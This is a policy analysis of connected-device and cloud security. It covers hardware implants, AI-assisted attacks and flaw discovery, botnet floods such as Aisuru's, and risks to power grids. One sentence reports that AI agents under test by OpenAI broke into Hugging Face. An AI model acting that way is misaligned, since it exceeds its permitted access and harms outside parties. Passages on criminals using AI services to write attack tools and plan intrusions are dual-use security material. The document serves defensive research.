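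Compromise rates would not reveal a hidden function that nobody has used. To find one, inspectors would have to buy devices at random from ordinary shops, take them apart, and check that the firmware matches source code they have read. They would have to repeat this as new batches arrive. One confirmed implant would prove that the maker, or someone in its supply chain, was willing to add it. A long series of clean devices would make widespread tampering increasingly unlikely, but it could not rule out tampering with a few targeted devices.

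Lawful control through updates is a different problem, because nobody doubts that makers have it. The open questions are who can approve an update, who can give that person orders and whether anyone has misused the power. The best lead is a Reuters report that someone in China switched off inverters in the United States in November 2024. It would be much stronger evidence if investigators established who gave the command and why. If the shutdown arose from a commercial dispute, it would show that a maker was willing to use its access against customers, while an order from Beijing would confirm the fear behind the policy.

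Chinese control over updates mainly concerns large solar and battery plants. According to Canary Media, Chinese companies such as Sungrow and Chint Power Systems supply most of the inverters for large American projects, while the American company Enphase and the Israeli company SolarEdge supply most of those on household roofs. Operators of large plants are also better able than homeowners to block or supervise a manufacturer's connection to its inverters.

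## How much AI adds to attacks on devices and cloud services

Factory passwords and old flaws were enough for Mirai and Flax Typhoon's botnet to take over hundreds of thousands of devices, without any known help from AI. Some people think AI changes the scale of the threat, since machines can now do work that used to take teams of experts. Others think it mainly lets more people carry out familiar attacks faster, mostly on neglected equipment. The recorded attacks better fit the second view, but research on finding flaws increasingly supports the first, especially since April 2026.

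*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could launch new cyberattacks before victims have repaired the damage from the last ones. The paper concedes that cyberattacks have mostly disappointed military planners. Russia tried to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, but the attacks were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper attributes these disappointments to human limits, which AI agents could remove. Analysts can study only so many targets, and a team that has used up one way into a system needs time to find another. The paper proposes measuring the effect of AI by the ratio of attack speed to recovery speed. If attacks come faster than repairs, outages accumulate, even if engineers could reverse each one by itself.

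Some of the limits are technical, though. An intruder's access depends on how the victim has set up its network, and it can vanish when an administrator changes a password or installs an update. AI can search for another way in more cheaply than a person can, but one may not exist. Two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for offensive security, so they may be inclined to expect a lot of such agents. Their ratio is still useful because it weighs repair and attack equally, and connected devices are much slower to repair than cloud services.

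### What attackers have done with AI

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how an unskilled, Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. A firewall controls the traffic entering an organization's network, so whoever takes it over is well placed to get further into the network. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write software. Amazon thought that so much software would normally have required a well-resourced team. The attacker then stole complete password databases from several organizations, possibly in preparation for ransomware.

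However, the firewalls' owners had left them open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. Almost everything harder that the attacker tried failed, and the attacker left well-defended networks for easier ones. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan.

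Amazon's investigators know this because the attacker left working notes on a public server. The notes are more credible than a criminal's boasts because they record repeated failures. They don't show how far the same person would have got without AI, but Mirai offers a rough comparison. It also guessed passwords, and it infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day, far more than the 600 firewalls this attacker compromised in 38 days. AI probably made more difference afterwards, when the attacker, who had only modest skill, worked through the internal networks of several organizations, which Mirai's operators never attempted.

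TuxBot, a set of programs for building and running a botnet, is a clumsier example. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered its source code and found that the developer had used a language model to write parts of it and had left in the model's safety disclaimer. About 70% of TuxBot worked. It could spread by guessing passwords and could flood a target with traffic, but most of its attempts to exploit flaws in devices failed. Unit 42 traced most of the bugs to AI-written code that nobody had checked.

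The parts of TuxBot that worked do roughly what Mirai did in 2016, and TuxBot draws heavily on earlier botnets, so the most distinctive thing AI added may have been the bugs. This is only modestly reassuring, because Unit 42's analysts easily repaired several of the broken features with AI and think it highly likely that better versions already exist.

American agencies have also seen AI-written code aimed at industrial equipment. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of an active threat to Siemens programmable logic controllers in the United States. The attackers were looking for internet-exposed controllers that were out of date or otherwise poorly protected. The agencies, quoted in SecurityWeek, described AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write tools for such attacks.

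According to George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction, so the agencies' statement about expertise is a judgment about what attackers can now attempt. By contrast, the Iranian-affiliated attackers who did interrupt work at American water and energy sites probably needed to exploit only basic weaknesses.

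In all these cases, people directed the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known AI-run attack and attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's own coding tool, Claude Code. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the campaign had about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and 80–90% of the work was automated. Most of the attacks failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

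The percentage is less informative than it sounds, because people who choose the targets and decide when to go ahead may supply most of the judgment even if AI carries out nine tasks in ten. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities it was describing. Still, a campaign against 30 organizations at once is on the scale that Bahrami and colleagues have in mind, and a spy may need only one or two successes. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

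The public record probably understates what skilled attackers do with AI. Amazon's attacker left notes on an open server, researchers obtained TuxBot's source code, and the espionage group used a service that Anthropic could monitor. A careful attacker running a downloaded model on private computers would leave much less evidence. These cases are good evidence of how careless attackers use AI, but poor evidence of how the best-resourced states use it.

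### Finding flaws in devices

An attacker who can't guess a password needs a flaw, and finding one in a device's firmware used to take an expert weeks or months. In November 2026, the security vendor Forescout published a study of AI's ability to find such flaws in 10 TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Many manufacturers build the same stack into their products, so a single flaw can affect industrial equipment, medical devices and network gear from unrelated companies.

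*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Forescout's team used a system built around Anthropic's Claude models and confirmed 99 flaws. Sixty-six were new, and just over half of the new ones were high or critical severity. Siemens found that three of its building controller lines were affected, and other makers were still checking their products.

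The work took about 90 hours, with 10 for the automated analysis and 80 for validation. Forescout compares this with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project from 2020 and 2021. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, explains that nine months is the researchers' own estimate of how long the same workload would have taken without AI.

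Nine months of full-time work by one person is about 1,500 hours, which would make the new method, at 90 hours, roughly 17 times as fast. (Counting nights and weekends would give a factor of more than 70.) The true saving is hard to estimate because the earlier project covered 14 stacks and the new one covered 10, seven of which Forescout had already studied. The 90 hours also exclude the time spent building the system, which drew on the team's years of research into this kind of software. An attacker without that background would need longer.

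The AI models cost only about $1,200 to $2,300 to run, or $18 to $35 for each new flaw, not counting wages. Most of the remaining work was sorting real flaws from false alarms. Of 312 separate candidates, fewer than a third were real. False alarms hurt defenders more than attackers, because a manufacturer has to consider every report, while an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works.

An attacker must still turn a flaw into an attack that works on a particular device, and devices differ a great deal in their chips and firmware. Forescout's researchers tested AI on this task too and concluded that its progress was beginning to reach low-level embedded systems, "although substantial barriers remain", according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. They also thought the cost of adapting an attack to related devices could fall substantially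 as models improve. Device owners could then lose much of the protection that this variety gives them today.

General-purpose models improved sharply at cyber tasks in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the advances made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month as among the largest AISI has observed. AISI's tests include a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A good score therefore shows that a model could attack a neglected network, the kind on which Amazon's attacker also succeeded.

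The number of known flaws is also rising. Forescout (2026) found 51% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled during 2026 and that half of the flaws found by AI could let an attacker run code remotely. Part of the increase must come from more people looking. The high share of serious flaws may partly reflect which code researchers choose to search, since they have little reason to spend money on code whose flaws would do little harm.

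Unit 42 ran an AI search of open-source software and checked the 14,090 findings against public records. Of these, 85 matched publicly recorded flaws, most of which became public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. Unit 42 infers that many organizations are scanning the same code and that attackers probably are too.

The small overlap between separate searches could also mean that a great many flaws remain, in which case fixing the ones defenders find may not deprive attackers of much. But false alarms would shrink the overlap too, so these numbers can't show how many real flaws there are.

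### How long defenders have a head start

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can monitor use and cut off customers who misuse it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have a head start roughly as long as the time open models take to catch up.

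In July 2026, AISI put that gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure of six to seven months for October 2026. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has grown again. Cost won't hold many attackers back, since a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, and about $46 and $1 with the two open models tested.

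Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren was right that open-weight models are catching up, but a lag of several months still helps anyone who can use the time. If a lag of six or seven months holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026. AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict whether these models will repeat the April jump.

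Half a year is plenty of time for a company that can update its software next week, but very little for the owner of a router that may stay in use for ten years.

### Why devices fall behind cloud services

A cloud provider runs its own software on its own machines, so once it has a fix for a flaw, its engineers can often install it everywhere within hours, and customers don't have to do anything. When the flaw is in a networking stack, the stack's developer has to write a fix, each device maker has to build it into the firmware of every affected model, and the owner has to install it or at least leave automatic updates on. The process stops if any of them has gone out of business or lost interest. The title of Pogorelec's article indicates that some of the flaws Forescout found are in discontinued products, with no maker left to fix them.

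Simple arithmetic shows why faster discovery hurts devices more. The average number of flaws that attackers know about and nobody has fixed equals the rate at which they learn of new ones multiplied by the time each stays unfixed. Suppose attackers learn of six serious flaws a year in some product, and AI doubles that to twelve:

| Time until a fix is in place | Unfixed flaws at six a year | Unfixed flaws at twelve a year |
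| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 0.016 on average | 0.033 on average |
| One year | 6 on average | 12 on average |
| No fix ever | 30 after five years | 60 after five years |

The inputs are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Doubling the rate at which flaws are discovered barely matters to a service whose flaws are fixed within a day, while an abandoned device becomes more vulnerable every year. Halving the repair time would cancel out the doubling, so a maker could in principle offset a large increase in discovery by speeding up its updates.

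Fixes can also help attackers, because comparing the new code with the old reveals what was wrong. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox updates automatically, so the delay was short, but a device maker that takes months to adopt a published fix for a shared component gives attackers far more time. Turning a fix into an attack would probably be harder for a device than for a browser, though, given the barriers that Forescout's researchers met in embedded systems.

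Cloud providers have some of the same trouble with their hardware. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years*, reports that Anthropic and Google found a flaw in EDK II, firmware code that server makers build into their machines. Operators must track the fix separately for each model they own. A big cloud company has staff for this, but a small firm with one old server may never hear of the fix.

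Central repair also does nothing for a customer whose password has been stolen, and a flaw in a shared service may expose every customer until the provider fixes it. It does help with connected devices when the fault is on the maker's servers. DJI, for example, could correct the fault that exposed its vacuums without relying on each owner. Flaws in a device's firmware are harder to fix this way, especially if the owner has disconnected the device from the maker's servers or the maker has shut those servers down.

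### What defenders gain

Software makers can use the same AI tools as attackers, and they start with the source code and permission to test it. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 specialized AI agents that helped researchers find 16 new flaws, four of them critical, in the networking and login software of Windows. Microsoft can fix its own code and send the fix to Windows computers automatically, so it can get the full benefit of finding a flaw before attackers do.

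Developers of shared components often have much less money and staff. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic now sends AI-written flaw reports, without human review, to open-source projects that have agreed to receive them. Skipping review saves time, which matters if attackers are running similar searches, but it leaves the sorting to the project's maintainers, who may be volunteers. If only a third of such reports were right, as in Forescout's study, a maintainer would have to examine three on average to find one real flaw. Unit 42 also expects maintainers to receive a growing number of reports of very uneven quality.

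Anthropic has also enlisted 11 companies in a program that brings Claude to the defenders of industrial systems. The program may help less than the number of flaws found suggests, because plants can't always stop their machinery to install updates. But AI could help a plant's engineers decide which of a hundred reported flaws affect their equipment, and which controllers to take off the internet first.

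Precautions that predate AI still work. The attacker Amazon described gave up on networks whose administrators had installed updates and closed unnecessary connections. Amazon therefore recommends mostly long-standing measures, including prompt updates, strong passwords and a second login check.

AI seems likely to help defenders most where one organization owns the software and can repair it quickly. A well-run cloud service might become safer than it was before, because its engineers can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. The owner of a router that its manufacturer no longer updates gets almost none of that benefit, because nobody will fix the flaws that AI finds.

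### What AI implies for each policy

If AI can find flaws in any maker's device, where a device was made becomes a poorer guide to how easily outsiders can break into it. The firewalls in Amazon's report came from Fortinet, an American company, and the threatened industrial controllers came from Siemens, a German one. A router designed and built in Ohio could contain the same networking stack as one from Shenzhen. AI thus weakens the argument based on past break-ins, which was already the weaker part of the case for keeping foreign-made devices out.

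AI makes control over a device's updates more important. When flaws are found faster, the device needs more frequent fixes, and its owner has to trust whoever sends them each time. An owner who blocks a Chinese maker's updates for fear of a hostile one will also miss fixes for flaws that criminals can now find more easily. This favors restricting particular suppliers over restricting places of production, since the danger lies in who can order an update. It also makes Lithuania's approach harder to carry out. Under that approach, a local company may have to install the updates, and it would have to check more of them with less time for each.

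AI might also reduce a government's need for a maker's cooperation. A state agency that can find flaws in American, Taiwanese or Chinese routers itself has less reason to order a Chinese company to let it in. A maker's access would remain valuable because a harmful update can reach every device of a model at once and looks like any other update. But the difference in risk between a suspect supplier's device and a trusted supplier's device with old firmware would shrink. China's two-day rule on reporting flaws will have the opposite effect if companies use AI to find more flaws in their own products, because the Chinese state will get early notice of more of them.

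AI may also weaken the argument, made by supporters of a broad ban, that inspection offers limited reassurance because the next update could change the software. Forescout's system could examine some software without source code, so a regulator might one day be able to check every firmware update from a suspect maker. That would make narrower limits easier to enforce.

Relying on such checks has drawbacks. A planted flaw can look exactly like a programmer's mistake, and a remote shutdown command is an ordinary feature in many inverters, so an AI tool that looks for errors might pass it. Holding back each update for inspection would also delay urgent repairs just when attackers have become faster at exploiting published fixes.

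Bahrami and colleagues want minimum security baselines for private companies, a position close to that of people who favor the same rules for every device. They also argue that open-weight models make "traditional supply-chain interdiction insufficient". This seems to refer to keeping AI technology away from adversaries rather than to router bans, but a similar point applies to those bans. Blocking imports of Chinese routers doesn't prevent anyone from downloading a model that finds flaws in the routers already in the country.

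The recorded attacks support common rules more directly. The attacker Amazon reported and TuxBot both relied on weak passwords, the first thing the British law on consumer devices addresses, though that law mostly doesn't cover business firewalls. A ban on factory passwords will do less good as AI makes other ways in easier, and how long makers support their devices will matter more. That favors the EU's five-year norm over the British law, which sets no minimum, and over the American approval process for foreign routers, which doesn't cover support periods.

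## Whether hijacked devices can disrupt networks and cloud services

Botnets of home devices can now produce floods of traffic more than five times as large as the biggest known at the end of 2024. The largest floods interrupted very little because they hit companies with enough capacity to withstand them. Smaller networks fared worse, as did some internet providers that weren't targets. Manufacturers' device clouds are a separate weakness, since a fault in one can expose or disable thousands of devices without any flood.

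### How large the floods have become

Engineers measure a flood mainly by how much data arrives each second. The attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2025 reached 15.72 trillion bits, or terabits, per second (Tbps). That is almost two terabytes every second, about as much as a large laptop drive holds. Providers also count packets and, for websites, requests. An attack can be enormous by one of these measures but ordinary by another. Packets are the small units into which computers divide data, and they matter because a router has to process each one however little it contains. Requests matter because a server may do a lot of work to answer a short one.

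All three figures are rates, not totals. The largest flood so far peaked at 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds, so it delivered at most about 137 terabytes. That is less than 5% of what Cloudflare blocked on an average day between July and September 2026. Cloudflare's network protects more than 20% of the web.

The largest DDoS attack on record at the end of 2024 reached 5.6 Tbps (Yoachimik and Pacheco, *Record-breaking 5.6 Tbps DDoS attack and global DDoS trends for 2024 Q4*). Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's leaked code, broke that record several times in 2025. It consists mostly of home routers, security cameras and video recorders (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

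Microsoft traced the October 24, 2025 attack on Azure to the Aisuru botnet, which sent traffic from more than 500,000 internet addresses to one endpoint in Australia. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Azure Fends Off ‘Largest DDoS Attack Ever Observed in the Cloud’* quotes Microsoft's claim to a record, but Cloudflare reported that another Aisuru flood that same month reached 29.7 Tbps, almost twice as much. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) gives two dates for that flood, October 6 and October 31. The 31.4 Tbps flood followed in November. The Hacker News (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and Kimwolf, a botnet of television boxes, and links both to a campaign that began on December 19 and reached 24 Tbps.

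Cloudflare announced no larger flood in its next two reports, but very large ones became more common for a while. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first half of 2026, 805 of them between April and June. In the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counted only 251, possibly because police had acted against four big botnets earlier in the year. The total number of attacks on its network rose to about three times that of a year earlier, but nearly all of them were small.

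Other companies report different trends. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout, which sells DDoS protection, recorded a 1,286% rise in very large attacks in the first half of 2026. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, the reverse of what Cloudflare found for that quarter. Each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own network or equipment, so none of these figures covers all attacks.

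Not every large flood comes from home devices. Woollacott blames hijacked cloud servers for some of the added intensity. In a reflection attack, the attacker tricks other people's servers into replying to the victim, and those servers send most of the traffic. Cloudflare says the mix of attacks shifted toward reflection in the first half of 2026, while Netscout found that direct attacks still made up 64% and were gaining share. Dobbins (2025) reports in *ASERT Threat Summary* that Aisuru's devices cannot send the forged traffic that reflection depends on. Some of the growth in 2026 may therefore have little to do with routers and cameras.

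### Why estimates of Aisuru's size differ

Cloudflare has published two very different estimates of Aisuru's size. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated 1 to 4 million infected machines, but the company's threat brief of December 10, 2025 gave about 500,000. The Chinese security firm XLab had reported about 300,000 in September 2025.

Researchers usually can't count infected devices directly, so they count the internet addresses that send traffic. This can count the same device more than once, because many providers give a home a new address from time to time. If 100,000 devices each changed address every two days, they would appear as 1.5 million addresses over a month. The method can also undercount, because an infected camera and an infected video recorder in one house usually share an address.

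Cloudflare found that 74% of Aisuru's addresses were active for two days or less. The devices may have changed addresses, or they may have left the botnet when their owners restarted them or rival botnets captured them. Either way, a count of addresses over three months will be far higher than a count on one day. The botnet was also growing, and had doubled in four weeks according to Cloudflare's brief.

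The top of the 1 to 4 million range for Aisuru's size looks doubtful. In March 2026, the US Justice Department said that Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets had hijacked a combined three million devices, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Kimwolf alone had infected millions of television boxes, which leaves far fewer than four million devices for Aisuru. The four million figure could still be right if Aisuru shrank a great deal over the winter.

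The number of devices in a botnet is only a rough guide to its power. A router on a fast fiber line can send far more traffic than one on an old telephone line, and Cloudflare found that Aisuru's hosts included rented cloud servers as well as home equipment.

### What the floods interrupted

Azure's defenses filtered the October attack with no visible effect on customers' services, according to CyberInsider. Cloudflare says its systems blocked the 29.7 and 31.4 Tbps floods automatically. Two weeks before the Azure attack, one with about the same peak hit TCPShield, which protects more than 50,000 servers for the game Minecraft, and had a very different result.

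| Date | Peak | What the flood hit | Reported result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 6.35 Tbps | Brian Krebs's website | Google's protection service blocked it | KrebsOnSecurity |
| October 8, 2025 | Over 15 Tbps | TCPShield | A network provider dropped TCPShield as a customer | KrebsOnSecurity |
| October 24, 2025 | 15.72 Tbps | One Azure endpoint | No visible effect | CyberInsider |
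| November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | Cloudflare's network | Blocked automatically | The Hacker News |

OVH, a large French hosting company, was the provider that dropped TCPShield. Steven Ferguson, a security engineer at the Australian provider that now protects TCPShield, told Krebs that the attacks had congested OVH's connections in Miami for several weeks. Aisuru had also knocked TCPShield offline briefly on September 28, and public uptime charts show short, repeated outages at other Minecraft hosts around the same time. Most of these outages were brief and affected games.

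The damage to other customers of the same internet providers is more worrying. Aisuru drew most of its traffic from infected devices in American homes, which share their providers' networks with their neighbors. In Ferguson's logs of the October 8 attack, 11 of the 20 largest sources were American internet providers, led by AT&T. Ferguson said the outgoing traffic was often heavy enough to slow service for customers with no infected device.

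Comcast, one of the providers Ferguson named, replied that its network was unaffected and could handle the traffic. Ferguson was watching from the receiving end and could only infer what was happening inside Comcast. But Roland Dobbins, an engineer at Netscout, describes similar and significant problems at several unnamed broadband operators, caused by outgoing floods above 1.5 Tbps. In some cases, the circuit boards that connect cables to large routers failed, which cut off traffic unrelated to the attack.

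Dobbins adds that mobile networks can suffer badly too, because their customers share limited radio spectrum. Netscout sells equipment that blocks outgoing floods, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its explanation is plausible. Most providers built their defenses to stop incoming attacks, and many have nothing comparable for traffic their own customers send out. Netscout was still reporting operational problems from outgoing floods in the first half of 2026.

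Aisuru's devices can't disguise their addresses, so a provider can trace the traffic to a particular customer and cut off the device or help clean it. However, Dobbins told Krebs that another botnet generally recaptures a cleaned device within minutes of its return to the internet.

The largest attacks on record are a poor guide to the harm that ordinary attacks cause. Cloudflare says more than nine in ten attacks are small by its standards, but most websites could not withstand even those. Recovery from an attack that lasted a few minutes can take hours or days, as engineers restart services and check their data, so even a minor attack could cost a small shop a day's sales.

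### Why large companies can absorb a flood

A filter helps only if it sits ahead of the bottleneck. If a flood of junk traffic fills a small company's connection, customers' traffic never reaches the company's equipment, however good that equipment is. A provider further upstream, with a much larger connection, has to filter out the junk.

Large providers discard attack traffic in many places at once. Cloudflare has data centers in more than 330 cities, and traffic from infected devices around the world goes to different ones. Data centers in 113 countries helped stop the 29.7 Tbps flood. Software identifies the traffic to discard, because most attacks end before a person could read the alert.

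Cloudflare says its network can carry 500 Tbps, about 16 times the largest recorded flood of attack traffic. The real margin is smaller, since ordinary traffic uses some of that capacity and spare capacity in one region may not help another. In 2020, Cloudflare's entire capacity was 35 Tbps, so the 2025 record would have nearly filled it. In July 2026, Netscout doubled the capacity of its own protection service to 33 Tbps (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*), which is only just above the record.

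Few organizations can afford enough network capacity to absorb these attacks themselves. Robert Coelho, who has spent years running protection services for game companies, told Krebs that a network now needs to spend at least a million dollars a month on capacity to deal with Aisuru's attacks. Coelho works in the business and may be quoting the high end, but even a tenth of that would be too much for a regional internet provider or a hospital. Organizations like these have to rent protection from one of the large companies.

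Paid protection works, but it makes many websites dependent on a few companies. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare disrupted its website delivery, login checks and email security. According to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*, Cloudflare's engineers first suspected the Aisuru botnet, then found that the cause was internal. The failure probably did more visible damage than any of the floods Cloudflare had absorbed, including the largest ever recorded.

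### Device clouds as a point of failure

A fault in a device cloud affects every product that depends on it. Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI robot vacuums, including their camera feeds. He could also switch on their microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes, according to Lichtenberg. TechSpot puts the total at more than 10,000 devices, including other DJI products.

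DJI disputes part of this story. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, it says its own staff found the flaw during a routine review in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. It also says the flaw affected some of its power stations (large portable batteries), most of the unusual activity came from researchers' tests, and it found no evidence of misuse. DJI sent out automatic patches on February 8 and 10, according to Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data*. TechRadar reported that the company was still fixing security holes when the story broke, but DJI has since said it has fully resolved the issue.

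Outsiders can't check DJI's claim about misuse, because only DJI has the server records. For some time, any owner with the right software could have watched thousands of other households, so who found the flaw first matters little for policy.

DJI also lists security certificates for the vacuum, without saying when it obtained them. They cover a European standard for consumer devices and the EU's requirements for radio equipment, and include a rating from UL Solutions, the company that was to run the US Cyber Trust Mark. The fault was in DJI's servers, so a laboratory could have examined the vacuum thoroughly without finding it. Common security rules that cover only the device could leave such faults undetected, which is a reason to extend them to the maker's servers, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does.

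This flaw put privacy at risk, but attackers probably could not have used it to add the vacuums to a botnet. Reports describe access to the vacuums' cameras, microphones and movement, but not a way to install new software on them.

XLab reported that in April 2025 the operators of the Aisuru botnet broke into the server that supplies updates for Totolink, a brand of cheap routers, and used it to spread their software to more devices. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, although XLab also published an image of the malicious script. If the report is right, customers may have infected their routers by following the usual advice to install updates. It would also mean that criminals can misuse a maker's updates without the maker's help.

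The cloud services that connected devices rely on can also fail without an attack. On October 20, 2025, a breakdown at Amazon Web Services, which rents servers to thousands of companies, made many websites and apps unavailable for hours. Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers stopped working properly in many homes, although the devices were not faulty. Amazon traced the breakdown to a defect in its automated software.

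Rules about foreign hardware would have made no difference to that outage, since Ring, Alexa and the servers all belong to an American company. Better passwords would not have helped either. Makers could reduce the harm by designing products whose basic functions still work when the servers are unreachable, such as a doorbell that can still ring a chime inside the house.

### Could home devices bring down a national network?

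Yoachimik and Pacheco write that anyone who rents part of the Aisuru botnet could "potentially inflict chaos on entire nations" by overwhelming the main networks that carry a country's traffic. They reason that if Aisuru disrupted American providers that were not even its targets, a deliberate attack on a poorly protected provider, hospital or emergency service would do far more damage.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, despite Comcast's denial, because Netscout saw similar trouble at several operators. A deliberate attack would probably also do more harm than an accidental one. But slower service for some of a provider's customers is much less severe than a national outage, which would require several operators to fail at once and stay down while their engineers tried to restore service.

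The gap exists in large part because most attacks are short. The record flood lasted 35 seconds, and nine in ten attacks on Cloudflare's network in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes. A Mirai-type attack in August 2026 ran for almost 50 hours, but Cloudflare does not give its peak, which may have been far smaller than the records. A long attack also gives providers time to trace the infected devices and block their traffic.

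The United States has many large operators with separate networks, while a small country may depend on one or two, so what happened in Florida is weak evidence of how a small country would cope. Service can also be lost on a large scale without a flood of traffic, as in the accidental Deutsche Telekom outage of 2016.

Aisuru's record is only limited reassurance, because its operators seem to have held back. Dobbins reports that they took steps to avoid hitting government, military and police targets, and most of their attacks were related to online games. Criminals who want to keep earning money have good reason not to provoke a national emergency, but a government at war might not show the same restraint.

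US officials have made a similar claim about single targets, saying that Aisuru and three other botnets launched attacks capable of knocking nearly any target offline (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). That may be true of targets without professional protection, but not of Azure or Cloudflare, which absorbed attacks of that size. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts some of the botnets' attacks at about 30 Tbps.

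Krebs, Netscout and Cloudflare describe congestion, equipment failures and short outages from Aisuru's attacks, but not a country losing its internet service. A flood of traffic that slows several providers for a few hours seems entirely possible, since attacks have already caused some operators serious trouble unintentionally. Companies that sell protection extrapolate from this to a nationwide outage lasting days, which assumes that attackers could sustain the flood after providers started cutting off the infected devices.

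## Whether hijacked appliances and inverters can disrupt a power grid

Some connected devices use or produce a lot of electricity, and an attacker who switched many of them on or off at once could upset the balance between supply and demand on a power grid. Researchers have debated since 2018 whether hijacked air conditioners and water heaters could cause a wide blackout this way, but nobody has recorded such an attack. Officials worry more about inverters than appliances, and the evidence about inverters includes a few real events.

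### Why supply and demand have to match

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce very nearly what customers are using at each moment. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. It is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, and it corresponds to the speed at which large generators spin. If customers suddenly use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If demand drops, the frequency rises. Losing a power station has much the same effect as a jump in demand.

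Operators forecast demand and schedule generators in advance. When something unexpected happens, several protections act automatically:

- The momentum of heavy spinning generators, called inertia, slows the change in frequency.
- Within seconds, generators with spare capacity raise their output. Over the following minutes, the operator's control system adjusts more generators to bring the frequency back to normal.
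- If the frequency falls too low, equipment disconnects preselected groups of customers, sparing places such as hospitals. Engineers call this load shedding.
- If load shedding is not enough, generators disconnect themselves to avoid permanent damage.

Other equipment disconnects overloaded power lines. The electricity then flows through the remaining lines and may overload those too, which can start a chain of failures.

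Operators have to run the high-voltage grid so that it can lose any one generator or line and still serve its customers. Local networks have no such requirement because their failures affect far fewer people, perhaps one neighborhood. Restarting the high-voltage system after a total blackout takes days, as Huang, Cardenas and Baldick explain in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019).

Grids cope with very large swings in demand when operators expect them. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of April 5, 2020, when the Indian government asked citizens to switch off their lights during the pandemic and national demand fell by 31 gigawatts. British operators prepare for the surge in demand when viewers get up after a big football match. These events are only partly reassuring,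 because an attack would come without warning.

### What the simulations disagree about

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated a botnet of high-wattage appliances such as air conditioners and heaters. They concluded that its operator could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. The operator could also make the grid more expensive to run, which would benefit a few power companies.

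The simulations began with an attacker who already controlled the appliances and could switch them together. Zhao, Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks*, note that earlier studies assumed some share of demand could be manipulated. Those studies did not examine how an attacker would capture so many devices, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

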